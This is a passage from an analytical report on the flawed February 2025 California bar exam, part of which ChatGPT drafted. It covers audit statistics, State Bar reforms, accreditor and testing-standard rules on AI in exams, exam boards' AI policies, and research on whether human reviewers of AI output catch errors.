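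| Source | Questions | Flagged for performance (95% interval) | Removed from scoring (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, through ACS | 29 | 13, or 45% (28–62%) | 6, or 21% (10–38%) |
| Kaplan | 117 | 19, or 16% (11–24%) | 17, or 15% (9–22%) |
| First-year exam bank | 54 | 8, or 15% (8–27%) | 6, or 11% (5–22%) |
| Kaplan and first-year bank together | 171 | 27, or 16% (11–22%) | 23, or 13% (9–19%) |

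The intervals use Wilson's method to allow for the small number of questions. If ACS had written hundreds more in the same way, the share with problems could plausibly have been anywhere from 28% to 62%. The gap between the AI-drafted questions and all the others is 29 percentage points, with an interval from 11 to 47, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The gap in removals is 7 points, with an interval from −5 to +25, which is compatible with no difference.

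The Daily Journal nevertheless used the removal rate to support candidates who had suspected AI because of typing errors and strange wording. The rate is too uncertain to support that suspicion, and the State Bar did not remove questions for their style.

Whether a question was removed from scoring is also a poor measure of its quality. The State Bar had always planned to leave 25 questions unscored, as NCBE does, and it kept 19 flagged questions, partly because it needed them to cover every topic. ACS had written its questions to fill gaps in topic coverage, which probably made them harder to drop.

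The reasons for removal are more informative than the totals. All six AI-drafted questions that the State Bar dropped had negative discrimination. Only 11 of the 171 questions not drafted by AI had this fault, and one of those had malfunctioned on screen. The difference between the two rates is 14 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 32. This comparison deserves somewhat less weight because the results themselves suggested it, but negative discrimination is the most serious statistical fault.

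On one of the six, a criminal law question, 34% of candidates chose the answer marked correct and 50% chose another. Either an error in the answer key or a second defensible answer would produce this pattern. Other AI-drafted questions were too easy. On two criminal law questions, 96% of candidates answered correctly, and the State Bar counted both. In all, seven flagged AI-drafted questions still counted toward candidates' scores.

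None of this shows that ChatGPT got the law wrong. Shortly before the exam, the subject-matter expert identified six questions that might be legally inaccurate, four from Kaplan and two from the first-year bank. None of the six was AI-drafted. With only 29 AI-drafted questions on the exam, that could easily be luck, but it fits the Swiss and Indian studies, where facts were not the model's main weakness.

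### Other explanations for the gap

ACS's questions were concentrated in two subjects, with 14 of the 29 in criminal law and seven in torts. If questions in those subjects were more likely to be flagged whoever wrote them, the comparison would be biased against the model.

Differences between subjects account for part of the gap. If ACS had flagged the AI-drafted questions at the overall rate for the 200 questions, it would have flagged about six of them. Adjusting for how often it flagged questions in each subject raises this to about eight, still well short of the actual 13. In criminal law, ACS flagged eight of the 14 AI-drafted questions and one of the other 15. In torts, it flagged four of the seven AI-drafted questions and seven of the other 21. In civil procedure, evidence and real property combined, it flagged none of the six AI-drafted questions and 11 of the other 78.

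But each subject covers many topics. The first-year bank had no questions on searches or confessions, and Kaplan wrote only four in all of criminal law, so there was almost nothing comparable to the model's questions on these topics. A good question about when the police need a warrant may be harder to write than one about the definition of burglary. The published figures can't rule this out, because they give each question's subject but not its topic.

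Pretesting, however, should have made the model look better. The State Bar carried over the 35 best-performing questions from the November trial, and 11 of these were AI-drafted. So 38% of the AI-drafted questions had already been through a trial, compared with 14% of the rest. This may also explain why no faults were found in civil procedure, evidence and real property. ACS wrote two questions per subject for the trial, and its six questions in those three subjects were probably among those carried over. If so, nearly all the faults were in questions that had not been tried on candidates.

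Differences in editing matter more for deciding what went wrong. A team of attorneys wrote, edited and checked Kaplan's questions in several rounds, and Kaplan revised them again after the State Bar's panels had commented. ACS, a firm of testing specialists, edited ChatGPT's drafts only for structure. Because the figures compare one whole process with another, they do not show how ChatGPT would have done if Kaplan's attorneys had used it. They also describe ChatGPT as it was in the autumn of 2024.

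Two doubts about the data remain. ACS analysed the performance of questions it had produced, though any favouritism would presumably have led it to flag fewer of them. The auditors also relied on the State Bar's tracking sheet for the characteristics of the questions and described the sheet as "of undetermined reliability", but they judged that the evidence as a whole supported their findings.

The AI-drafted questions appear to have been worse on average, and the hurried process around them was probably much of the reason. But 27 of the 40 flagged questions came from the other two sources, so the exam would still have been weak if the State Bar had banned AI and kept the same schedule.

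### Was using AI the mistake?

Mary Basick, an assistant dean at the University of California, Irvine, law school, called the exam "worse than we imagined" after the disclosure, Fortune reported. She objected to non-lawyers using AI to draft the questions. Katie Moran, who teaches law at the University of San Francisco, objected that the State Bar had also paid the same company to assess the questions. The State Bar's petition and the audit later confirmed the facts behind both complaints.

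The case for barring non-lawyers from drafting questions is less clear. One could argue that the drafter's background does not matter if competent lawyers check the questions, and point out that the lawyers at Kaplan wrote four of the six legally doubtful ones. Basick's objection is stronger for the wrong answers, since a lawyer who teaches criminal procedure knows which mistakes students make.

Other critics objected to the new multiple-choice section as a whole. An opinion article in the Daily Journal argued that the new questions had substantially changed the preparation candidates needed, and that the State Bar had therefore broken the law requiring notice of such changes. That objection would apply even if Kaplan had written every question.

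The State Bar defended the questions but conceded that its staff had failed to communicate. Wilson expressed "confidence in the validity" of the multiple-choice questions, according to Government Technology. Alex Chan, who chaired the Committee of Bar Examiners, said that AI had been used for only a small subset of the questions, and not necessarily to create them. The April 29 petition contradicted the second claim, stating that ChatGPT had produced the drafts. The committee was one of the bodies that staff had not informed, which may explain Chan's error. *California Supreme Court Demands Answers on AI Use in Bar Exam Questions* reports that State Bar leaders acknowledged a communication "breakdown", and the petition states that the decisions "were not clearly communicated to State Bar leadership".

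The word "breakdown" understates the fault. It suggests that a working channel failed, but the State Bar had no rule about which decisions staff had to pass upwards. It also makes the fault sound like a lapse in internal courtesy. The people who most needed the information were the members of the Committee, who could have asked for more review, and the justices, who had approved the exam based on a different description of it.

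Chan had a better argument in the Supreme Court's order of October 2024, which urged the State Bar to review whether new technologies such as AI could make testing more reliable or cheaper. The auditors accepted this and concluded that using AI to develop questions was "not inherently problematic". They faulted the State Bar for making the change without a structured process and without telling its governing bodies. They also found that allowing ACS to use AI had increased the risk of questions performing badly. That is consistent with their first conclusion, because a licensing body may reasonably take such a risk if it knows about it and checks more carefully as a result. But the order did not give the State Bar permission to use AI unannounced, and staff had already asked ACS for questions when the court issued it.

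The State Bar's petition also gave an incomplete answer about expert review. In it, the State Bar told the court that a subject-matter expert had reviewed every question before the exam began. The auditors found that 23 questions had gone into the exam without the expert's review, because staff wanted to preserve the statistics from the November trial. The expert did look at all 200 questions in a final check 12 days before the exam, so the statement may be literally true. But by then the State Bar had already printed the papers and loaded the questions into the exam software, and it made no corrections.

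### The court's questions and rule 9.6

Within days of the disclosure, the Supreme Court asked the State Bar how and why it had used AI, what it had done beforehand to ensure that the questions were reliable, and whether it had removed any of them from scoring, according to At the Lectern's *AI, the bar exam, and the Supreme Court* (2025), a post on a law firm's blog about the court. The State Bar replied with a table giving the difficulty, discrimination and pattern of answers for each of the 29 questions. In an order of May 2025, the court wrote that it "remains concerned" about how the questions had been drafted, including the undisclosed use of AI, and that it would await the results of the audits. This is accountability in Bovens's full sense, because a forum with power over the State Bar asked specific questions, received figures that outsiders could check, and said that it was not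 satisfied.

The court also lowered the passing score and ordered a return to the traditional in-person format. In September 2025 it amended the exam rules. The new rule 9.6, which took effect on October 1, requires the Committee to review all exam questions and publish standards for choosing the experts who check them, according to the California Courts' *California Supreme Court Approves Amendments to Rules Governing the Bar Exam* (2025). Anyone proposing a change to the exam must analyse what the change would cost, the staff and time it needs, and whether it has already worked under similar conditions. A contractor that drafts questions must have no financial interests that could conflict with drafting them fairly.

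If the rule had existed in 2024, the requirement on staff and time would have forced the State Bar to defend its six-month schedule in writing. The requirement that the Committee review every question is harder to assess. It makes a named body answerable, but reviewing hundreds of questions takes a lot of work, and a committee could satisfy the rule by approving what its staff submitted.

A legislative analysis of California's *SB 253* also questioned the direction of the reform. It noted that the Chief Justice had promised a more active role for the court after the exam, while the rule changes then under discussion appeared to give more authority to the State Bar and the Committee and to reduce the court's own oversight. The criticism has some force, but the court kept its power to approve standards for the experts, and a court is poorly placed to notice in October that an exam has no questions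 on confessions.

### Reforms inside the State Bar

The State Bar began reorganising before the court changed the rules. It created the post of chief of admissions in February 2025. In April it separated the staff who develop the exam from those who administer it, and appointed a director of exam development who reports to the chief. In June the Committee approved a plan to recruit 21 subject-matter experts, three for each subject, in place of one for the whole exam. The court approved new standards for choosing experts and panel members that December.

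In November 2025 the State Bar adopted a framework for generative AI under which the Board must approve any use of AI to develop or draft bar exam questions. This rule would have brought the October 2024 request before the Board if staff had known about it and followed it. It would not have applied to a similar request that ACS's employees write the questions by hand, although the lack of legal expertise and the missing approval would have been just as serious. Covering such requests would take a wider rule that defines which changes to the exam are substantial and requires staff to report them to the executive director and the governing bodies.

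The State Bar still had no such rule at the time of the audit in July 2026, almost a year and a half after the exam. The auditors gave it until January 2027. In its response 60 days later, the State Bar said that a new exam framework would set out which decisions staff must escalate, and that staff would present the framework to the Committee on October 10 and implement it on November 20. The California State Auditor's *Recommendations* lists this recommendation and the other five as pending. That status reflects the 60-day response, so it does not show whether the State Bar has since put the rule into effect. The next progress report is due in January 2027, and the auditors change a recommendation's status only after examining the evidence.

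### The investigation that the Board dropped

In March 2025 the Board ordered an independent internal investigation focused on the multiple-choice questions, then paused it while the auditors worked. In August 2026 the State Bar of California (2026) told the court by letter that the Board would not resume it. The Board reasoned that the audit had covered the subject thoroughly, that the State Bar no longer used the questions and had already made improvements, and that the money would do more good elsewhere.

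These reasons are sensible if the purpose was to improve future exams, but weaker if it was to establish who was responsible. The audit explains how the decision came about and which rules were missing, but not who decided to have ACS write the questions. An investigator who concentrated on that might have found out, or might at least have established that there was no single decision. The public could still have gained little, since the investigation was legally privileged and the State Bar might have kept its findings confidential. The executive director and the director of admissions had also left their posts by the time of the audit, which limited the options for discipline.

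As a result, the State Bar answered for the choice as an institution, and no individual did so publicly. Thompson's objection to this arrangement seems apt. The State Bar covered the exam's costs partly by raising fees, including those for out-of-state lawyers who represent a client in California, though these lawyers had nothing to do with the exam.

### The move to the national exam

On July 15, 2026, six days after the audit, the Supreme Court approved the State Bar's recommendation to adopt NCBE's new national exam, the NextGen Uniform Bar Exam, from July 2028. Before making the recommendation, the State Bar had prepared a risk-benefit analysis under the new rule 9.6. That analysis, *Exploring Options for the Future Bar Examination in California* (State Bar of California, 2026), found the national exam cheaper, less risky and easier to run than one of California's own. The court also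 told the Committee to propose a separate California component by February 2027 (California Courts, *California Supreme Court Approves Adoption of NextGen Uniform Bar Exam*, 2026). If the court accepts that component, the State Bar will return to developing exam content, and the unfinished rules on review and reporting will matter again.

For the rest of the exam, NCBE will write the questions, and the State Bar will be unable to change the software or choose another supplier, but candidates will still depend on the State Bar for their licences. Washington State, which had to scrap its first administration of the NextGen exam in 2026, offers an early warning (Hill, 2026, *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*). The Washington State Bar Association set up a fund to reimburse candidates, and NCBE contributed $50,000. The state association therefore took the lead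 in answering to candidates for an exam that NCBE had developed.

NCBE's long development process and its practice of pretesting every question should prevent many of the faults that appeared in February 2025, but outsiders may find its exam harder to check. The State Bar held the data and was under the court's authority, so it could give the court statistics for each AI-drafted question. NCBE does not publish such figures for its current multiple-choice exam. If it follows the same practice with NextGen, California will probably have to negotiate for access, and would be better placed to do so before 2028 than after a disputed exam.

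## What accreditors and testing standards require of certifying bodies

The State Bar of California had to explain its exam because the state's Supreme Court has power over it. Many certifying bodies are private organisations that no court directly oversees. A board that certifies radiologists or specialist nurses, for example, answers mainly to its own governors and to its accreditor, if it has one.

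Accreditation can bind a certifying body without any law. The accreditor publishes standards, and the certifying body applies and submits evidence that it meets them. Reviewers can ask for more evidence during the application and at intervals afterwards. If they find a breach, the certifying body must correct it or risk losing its accreditation. That threat is much stronger where employers or governments recognise only credentials from accredited bodies. The accreditor is a forum in Bovens's terms because it can demand explanations and impose consequences. Candidates have neither power, and they may have to pay to read the standards.

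### NCCA's rules on AI

The National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) is an American accreditor with 23 standards, which cost non-members $75 according to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *NCCA Standards and Revisions*. Its rules on AI are in its free *National Commission for Certifying Agencies Guidance Document* (2025), released on April 2, a few weeks after the California exam. NCCA appears not to have replaced them.

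NCCA treats its AI guidance as part of the official commentary on its standards and may base accreditation decisions on it. The central rule is that AI cannot be the final authority in any function that requires professional judgement, such as deciding who may sit an exam, setting the passing standard, or choosing which questions to drop afterwards. The guidance exempts older adaptive software, which selects questions by fixed rules.

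Subject-matter experts must review everything that AI generates for exam questions. The certifying body must also document what the AI did and assess the questions statistically, as it would assess questions by human writers. Treating both kinds of question the same may not be enough, because the most common weakness of model-written questions is implausible wrong options, which show up mainly in candidates' answers. The guidance adds no requirement to pretest model-written questions before they count toward scores.

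NCCA also requires a firewall between exams and training. A model that helps write preparation courses may use public documents, such as the exam's published outline, but must not have access to confidential questions or scoring guides. This prevents leaks, but it doesn't remove the risk Wang and colleagues studied, that a model may be able to produce similar questions from public documents alone.

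The confidentiality rules affect everyday use more. Certifying bodies must keep confidential material out of prompts to external models that unauthorised people could access. For example, FSBPT suggests asking a model for wrong options, which involves showing it the question. An expert who did this at home with an ordinary chatbot account could easily break the rule, so the certifying body would have to supply a secure system.

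Certifying bodies "remain ultimately accountable" for a contractor's use of AI, and they must investigate an AI system before choosing it. The California auditors applied the same principle to the State Bar, but here an accreditor can enforce it.

The rules on chatbots are weaker. A certifying body must tell people that AI wrote the answer, add a disclaimer that the answer is only general information, and have staff available to correct mistakes. A candidate who missed an exam because a chatbot gave the wrong date would get a correction from a human, but the guidance does not require the certifying body to offer another date or refund the fee, and the disclaimer might help it refuse to do either.

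### Who gets a second look at a score

NCCA's rules on scoring are hard to reconcile. The standard on awarding credentials requires qualified people to review and approve any AI output that contributes to a certification decision, but the standard on scoring requires only systematic checks, not human review of each score. A separate rule requires a human-led review before an adverse decision becomes final. If failing an exam counts as an adverse decision, the most natural way to combine these rules is for examiners to review every fail and a sample of the passes.

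Suppose a model marks the essays of 1,000 candidates. It fails 300 and passes 700, but 20 of the passes are wrong. Examiners re-mark all 300 fails and a random 5% of the passes, or 35 candidates. On average they will find one of the 20 mistakes, and they have about a 35% chance of finding none.

Candidates whom the model wrongly failed would therefore get individual attention, but patients or clients would be protected from those it wrongly passed only if the sample happened to include those candidates. A certifying body could do better without enlarging the sample by taking all 35 from just above the pass mark, where a small marking error is most likely to change the result. NCCA allows such targeted samples but does not require them.

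### Would these rules have stopped the California exam?

The guidance came too late for the February 2025 exam, but the exam is still a good test of it. The rule on expert review would probably have made little difference, because panels of lawyers had looked at the questions ChatGPT drafted and the State Bar could have claimed to comply. The State Bar would have had more trouble with the duty to document AI's role and set up a procedure for overseeing it.

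NCCA's reporting rules might have helped more. An accredited programme must disclose its use of AI in its first application, annual reports and five-yearly renewal applications, and must give notice of any "material change". Using AI to write questions does not automatically count as a material change, but changing how experts take part or how the programme reviews questions may. Moving the drafting from Kaplan's attorneys to a firm of testing specialists that used a chatbot would arguably have qualified.

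The programme decides whether a change is material. The State Bar's leaders could not have reported something they did not know, and an annual report might have arrived only after the exam. An accreditor in NCCA's position would most likely have found out when everyone else did. The rules could still have helped earlier by giving the admissions staff a written reason to tell their superiors, but the staff would have had to know the rules and see an email to a contractor as covered by them.

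### The international standard

ISO/IEC 17024 is the main international standard for bodies that certify people. Two standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish it, and separate accreditors check whether certifying bodies comply. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), replaced the 2012 edition and added requirements for the use of AI.

Clause 6.5 of the final draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) sets requirements for certifying bodies that use AI in any part of the certification process. They must monitor the AI continuously, have subject-matter experts validate the results, and ensure that the people overseeing it are competent. They must also demonstrate that their use of AI is valid, reliable and fair, even if no one has shown that a question was bad.

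A certifying body would find little support in the text for arguing that drafting questions is not part of the certification process, because the process includes assessment, and another clause counts people who develop exam content among those involved in assessment. The definition of AI is more open to dispute. It covers an "autonomous system" that performs functions such as reasoning and learning, so a certifying body could argue that a chatbot is not autonomous if it only responds to an employee's prompts. NCCA avoided this problem by naming large language models in its definitions.

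The clause most relevant to California requires a certifying body to take full responsibility for outsourced work, have an enforceable agreement with each contractor, make sure the contractor is competent, and keep records to prove it. The clause does not mention AI. Anyone who asked whether ACS was competent to draft questions on criminal law would have seen the problem, whether or not it used ChatGPT.

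The draft also makes certifying bodies answerable to people other than the accreditor, which NCCA's guidance on AI mostly does not. Its definition of a complaint covers dissatisfaction from any individual or organisation that expects a response, so a patient could complain as well as a candidate. The certifying body must have insurance, reserves or something similar to cover its liabilities. The February draft of ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025) would have made certifying bodies publish the context and extent of their AI use, but the final draft only requires them to tell people who communicate or interact with AI.

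The accreditors' international association has given certifying bodies 36 months to move to the new edition, according to IAS (2026), one of the accreditors. That is generous given how much language models changed between 2024 and 2026. Another accreditor, PJLA (2026), began accepting applications under the new edition on September 1, 2026. It wants a signed declaration of conformity from each certifying body by March 31, 2028, and accreditation to the old edition ends a year after that. A certifying body could therefore stay accredited into 2029 without meeting the new clause on AI, although the general rules on fair and valid exams apply throughout.

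PJLA's checks look fairly demanding. Its assessors may interview staff, review exams, evaluate exam statistics and sample the records of certification decisions. A false declaration breaches the conditions of accreditation, and PJLA can suspend or withdraw accreditation if the certifying body does not correct the problem in time.

### Standards that no accreditor enforces

The American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main reference for American psychometricians. They made the 2014 edition free to read in 2021 (NCME, *Testing Standards*). Burstein, LaFlair and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* that this edition covers AI as it was in 2014, mainly software for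 scoring essays and speech. Its general requirement for evidence that a test suits its purpose still applies to questions from a language model.

A new edition of the Standards is in preparation, and AERA announced the revision committee in June 2024 (*Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024). *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, reports that the testing specialists who responded wanted the new edition to cover AI and automation. At a session in 2026, AERA and NCME presented major proposed changes to the operations chapters, which include those on test development, scoring and the rights of test takers, and asked members to respond.

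Critics, expert witnesses and accreditors can cite the *Standards*, and a test maker who departs from them may have to explain why. But the organisations that publish the *Standards* do not accredit exams against them, so test makers are held accountable only if someone with power takes up the matter.

The Association of Test Publishers (ATP), a trade association, offers more specific advice. Its AI group of about 20 specialists has published white papers on AI policies, on generative AI in test development and, in January 2026, on human oversight, according to NBME's *Kimberly Swygert reelected to ATP Board of Directors* (2026). Kimberly Swygert of NBME leads the group with an executive of the assessment software company Learnosity. Ye Tong, also an NBME executive, co-chairs the committee revising the *Standards* (NBME, 2024).

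Exam makers are thus helping to write the rules by which others will judge them. This is normal in self-regulation and has a good justification, since few outsiders know how to build an exam. The speakers at the 2026 session on the *Standards* also included people from four universities. But exam makers obviously benefit from rules that are inexpensive to meet, and it would be reassuring if candidates and patients also took part.

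Duolingo went further and wrote its own rules. Universities use its English test, which is not a licensing exam, for admissions, and the company uses AI to generate questions, score answers and detect plagiarism. Burstein and colleagues, most of whom worked for Duolingo, describe four standards: validity and reliability; fairness; privacy and security; and accountability and transparency. The company reviewed the literature and existing testing standards, consulted its own specialists and one outside expert, and published the result for public comment.

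Duolingo's rules are substantive. For a reading task, for example, human experts first define what kind of reading the test should measure, and people review the passages that AI generates. Burstein and colleagues also report validating the standards against the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for managing AI risks. They describe a comparison of principles, in which Duolingo's four match four of the framework's characteristics. This comparison does not show that Duolingo follows its own rules, and no outsider can penalise the company for breaking them, though universities could stop accepting the test.

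Burstein and colleagues distinguish guidelines, which make high-level recommendations, from standards, which set out practices that people can carry out. These labels don't reliably show how binding the rules are. A certifying body can lose its accreditation for not following NCCA's "guidance", while Duolingo's "standards" depend on Duolingo to enforce them.

| Rules | Who owes what to whom | Evidence | Sanction |
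|---|---|---|---|
| NCCA | An accredited programme owes NCCA compliance and disclosure of its AI use | Records of AI's role, audits, annual reports | Loss of accreditation |
| ISO/IEC 17024 | A certifying body owes its accreditor conformity, and owes a notice to people who interact with AI | Proof of validity, reliability and fairness; records on contractors | Correction, then suspension or withdrawal |
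| AERA, APA and NCME *Standards* | Test makers owe sound practice to those who take and use tests | Evidence that scores suit their purpose | None directly; critics and courts can cite them |
| ATP white papers | Members receive advice | No outside check | None directly |
| Duolingo's standards | Duolingo makes promises to test takers and universities | Its own documentation | Loss of trust or customers |

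### What exam boards have promised

Individual boards have reached different conclusions about using AI to draft exam content. The American Board of Radiology prohibits generative AI for producing this content, including images. In *From the Board of Governors*, its leaders Kaufman, Canon and Wagner (2026) also insist that people remain responsible for scores and certification decisions. They consulted an IT firm and three radiologists certified by the board. They remain open to supervised trials in low-risk areas, including ones that might improve the exam's coverage or question pool.

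A ban on AI use is easy to understand and any breach is clear-cut, but breaches are hard to detect. Volunteers write many exam questions on their own computers, and the dental reviewers in the study by Damor and colleagues could not tell a model's questions from a teacher's. A board with a ban therefore depends on its writers' honesty, and it could miss AI use that a more permissive board would record. It could reduce this risk by having each writer sign a declaration with every question.

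NBME allows AI to be used in drafting questions. In research on question writing, it has had models produce "starter drafts", which doctors and other experts then rewrite and check. Heather McNaw, who co-chairs a committee for the US medical licensing exam, reports in NBME's *Annual Transparency Report* (2026) that many of these drafts saved writers time, which they could spend improving the reasoning and the wrong options. But she finds it easier to start from scratch when a question requires several layers of decision. Her experience fits the research on wrong options and suggests that boards should decide by question type whether a human or an AI writes the first draft.

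Victoria Yaneva, NBME's director of data science, argues in the report that AI "cannot be held accountable because it lacks agency and intent". That means some person or organisation must be accountable instead, but it doesn't settle which one. NBME names its board of directors, advisory council and exam committees among those who review its decisions, but most of these are parts of NBME. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which shares responsibility for the licensing exam, is a more independent check.

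The report gives the number of visitors to NBME's website (2.4 million) but not the number of questions that began as AI drafts or the share that experts rejected. An outsider could judge the quality of the oversight better from those two figures than from the general assurances.

Other testing bodies besides NBME are trying this. *Smarter Faster Aligned* (2026), a session at a test publishers' conference in March 2026, presented work from three medical licensing programmes that had used AI to summarise literature, match questions to the exam's plan and help generate questions. In law, the State Bar of California has taken a middle course by leaving each decision about using AI to its Board.

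A published policy does not by itself create a body that the board must answer to, since the board can rewrite or ignore the policy. But it gives other people a specific commitment to hold the board to. If a radiology candidate learned that a model had written part of the exam in violation of the policy, the candidate could cite that violation, which is a stronger complaint than a general objection to AI.

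### Who checks the bodies that need no accreditor

Accreditation is usually voluntary, and it has the least force over the most powerful organisations. A private certifying body that loses its accreditation may lose candidates to a competitor, but a licensing body would keep its candidates because the law requires its licence. The remaining checks are legislatures, courts and public auditors, which rarely look at an exam until something has gone wrong.

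Some organisations, such as NBME and NCBE, write exams but issue no licences, so rules for certifying bodies reach them mainly through the licensing bodies they supply. Under the outsourcing clause of ISO/IEC 17024, a licensing body would have to monitor the exam maker's competence. A small state board would struggle to do that for a national organisation with far more expertise, and the board may have no other supplier.

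It is too early to judge enforcement, even for accredited bodies. NCCA's rules on AI are less than two years old and its renewal cycle lasts five years, so many programmes have not yet had a full review under them. The transition to the new ISO/IEC standard has barely begun. If no accreditor has yet punished a breach involving AI, that is weak evidence that certifying bodies comply or that accreditors are lenient.

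The more lasting problem is that accreditors depend heavily on what the certifying body reports to learn of a breach between reviews. Candidates could be a second source, but NCCA requires public disclosure of AI's role only in scoring, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 17024 requires notice only to people who interact with AI. A candidate who suspected that a model had written a bad question would usually have no way to confirm it, and so would have little to put in a complaint.

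## Whether human review makes anyone responsible

Almost every rule on using AI in exams depends on expert review. NCCA requires it for anything a model writes, NBME has experts rewrite its models' drafts, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reasoning is that a qualified person who approves a question becomes responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. The argument has five premises:

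1. The reviewer knows the subject well enough.
2. The reviewer has enough time.
3. The reviewer is independent of whoever produced the question.
4. A careful reviewer could detect the flaw.
5. The reviewer has the power to stop the question from being used.

If all five hold, it is fair to ask the reviewer why a flawed question got through. If one fails, the reviewer has still signed the form, but responsibility lies mostly with whoever chose the reviewer, set the deadline or ignored the objection. Even a perfect review doesn't release the certifying body from responsibility. It makes the reviewer answerable too, but only for flaws that a reader could have seen.

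### California's panels and expert

The State Bar of California had two layers of review. The first was panels with 17 members in total: nine people from law schools, six recently licensed lawyers and two people the California State Auditor lists as legal experts. The State Bar had no written qualifications for panel members, and staff began by inviting people they had worked with or knew through law schools. *Seeking Volunteers to Validate the New California Bar Exam Multiple-Choice Questions* (2024), a recruitment notice in San Francisco Attorney Magazine, told lawyers that having passed the exam gave them enough knowledge to take part. That is probably enough to judge whether a question suits a new lawyer, but I doubt it is enough to decide whether a question about confessions has two defensible answers.

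According to the notice, the unpaid panellists reviewed 50 questions a day between 8:00 and 4:30, first alone and then as a group. That is about ten minutes per question, before subtracting time for lunch and training. A panel can answer a question and debate the wrong options in that time, but it can't look up much law.

In the second layer of review, one expert checked the answer keys and edited the questions in all seven subjects. He received the questions in eight batches, and the auditors concluded that having only one expert limited the depth of the legal review and put him under significant time pressure. The table shows the result of each stage for the 29 questions that the State Bar later left out of scoring.

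| Stage | Questions seen | Problem found | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 29 | 17 | 12 |
| Expert's first review | 25 | None left after his own revisions | 25 |
| Admissions office's approval | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Expert's final check | 29 | 13 (six possible legal errors, seven minor corrections) | 16 |

These figures are hard to interpret. People wrote 23 of the 29 questions, so the figures are mainly about review in general, not review of a model's work. Some of the 29 were also good questions. According to the State Bar of California, ACS dropped eight questions just to bring the total down to 175. One of these, on contracts, had a difficulty of 66% and a discrimination of 0.23, both within the targets, so a reviewer who approved it made no mistake. Another 17 had negative discrimination, which nobody had asked the reviewers to predict and which experts probably cannot predict.

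The auditors also didn't publish how often the panels objected to the 171 scored questions. The panels objected to 59% of the unscored ones. If they objected to the scored ones just as often, their objections didn't help predict which questions would fail. If they objected to only 10% of the scored ones, their objections were very useful.

The expert marked 66 of the 200 questions in his final check, which allows a rough comparison with ACS's initial choices. He had marked nine of the 25 questions ACS chose to drop (36%) and 57 of the 175 it chose to keep (33%). Most of his marks were for wording and grammar, so there was little reason to expect a closer match. Two of the questions he considered legally doubtful had been among the best performers in the November trial, so good statistics cannot replace a legal check.

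He was hired to find legal errors, but the auditors' counts imply that four of the six legally doubtful questions had passed his first review. The other two were among the 23 exam questions that skipped it. He may have missed the problems, somebody may have introduced them in later editing, or the State Bar's tracking sheet, which the auditors did not consider fully reliable, may be wrong. In any of these cases, the recorded approval was poor evidence that the final questions were legally correct.

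The fifth premise failed most clearly. The panels could only make recommendations. The expert could edit questions in his first review, but his final check came too late to correct anything. Because of his objections, the State Bar left the six doubtful questions out of scoring, but candidates still spent time on them in the exam.

### Checking one's own work

Reviewers are less likely to notice a mistake in something they helped to produce, because they know what it was supposed to mean. Burke (2025), in *AI-Assisted Exam Variant Generation*, describes an instructor at a Swiss university who used ChatGPT to write versions of exams for two business courses. The instructor set the limits, wrote the prompts, checked the results and kept a record of every exchange. The checks caught problems such as vague time periods and cut-offs that left students with no data to analyse. That arrangement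 seems reasonable for a college course, but if a licensing exam were written this way, nobody else would be there to notice what the instructor had overlooked.

California had weaker versions of the same problem. ACS trained the panels and compiled their verdicts, including those on the questions it had drafted with ChatGPT, though the panels didn't know which questions those were. The expert gave his 25 approvals after revising the questions himself, so he was partly approving his own wording.

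A second reviewer is worth paying for if their judgment is independent of the first's. Suppose 10 of 200 questions are wrong and each reviewer catches 60% of the errors. One reviewer would leave four errors, and two independent reviewers would leave one or two. But the second may catch almost nothing more if both learned the same outdated rule, or if the second sees the first's approval and checks less carefully. Having panellists read each question alone before discussing it, as California did, is an inexpensive safeguard.

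### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Hiding the source of each question probably gave California's panels some protection against this bias. Reviewers elsewhere will often know that they are checking a model's work. Most experiments on how people do this come from medicine.

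In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in the randomised trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20.

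Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably closer to 28 points. But every doctor in the trial had access to the model, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other.

Checking a finished draft is closer to what exam reviewers do. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied primary care doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

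Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. An exam reviewer who starts with a long run of sound questions may similarly miss flawed ones later.

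*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. If a model supplies a reason for each answer key, reviewers should answer the question themselves before they read the reason.

Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check the ratings. Given one planted error and one correct rating, the experts would agree less with the error 77% of the time. Yet they rarely revised their own ratings. They may have been right not to where those ratings were already sound, so the study does not prove that they let errors through. Still, the result is a good reason for a certifying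 body to record reviewers' doubts as well as their verdicts.

### Evidence that review can work

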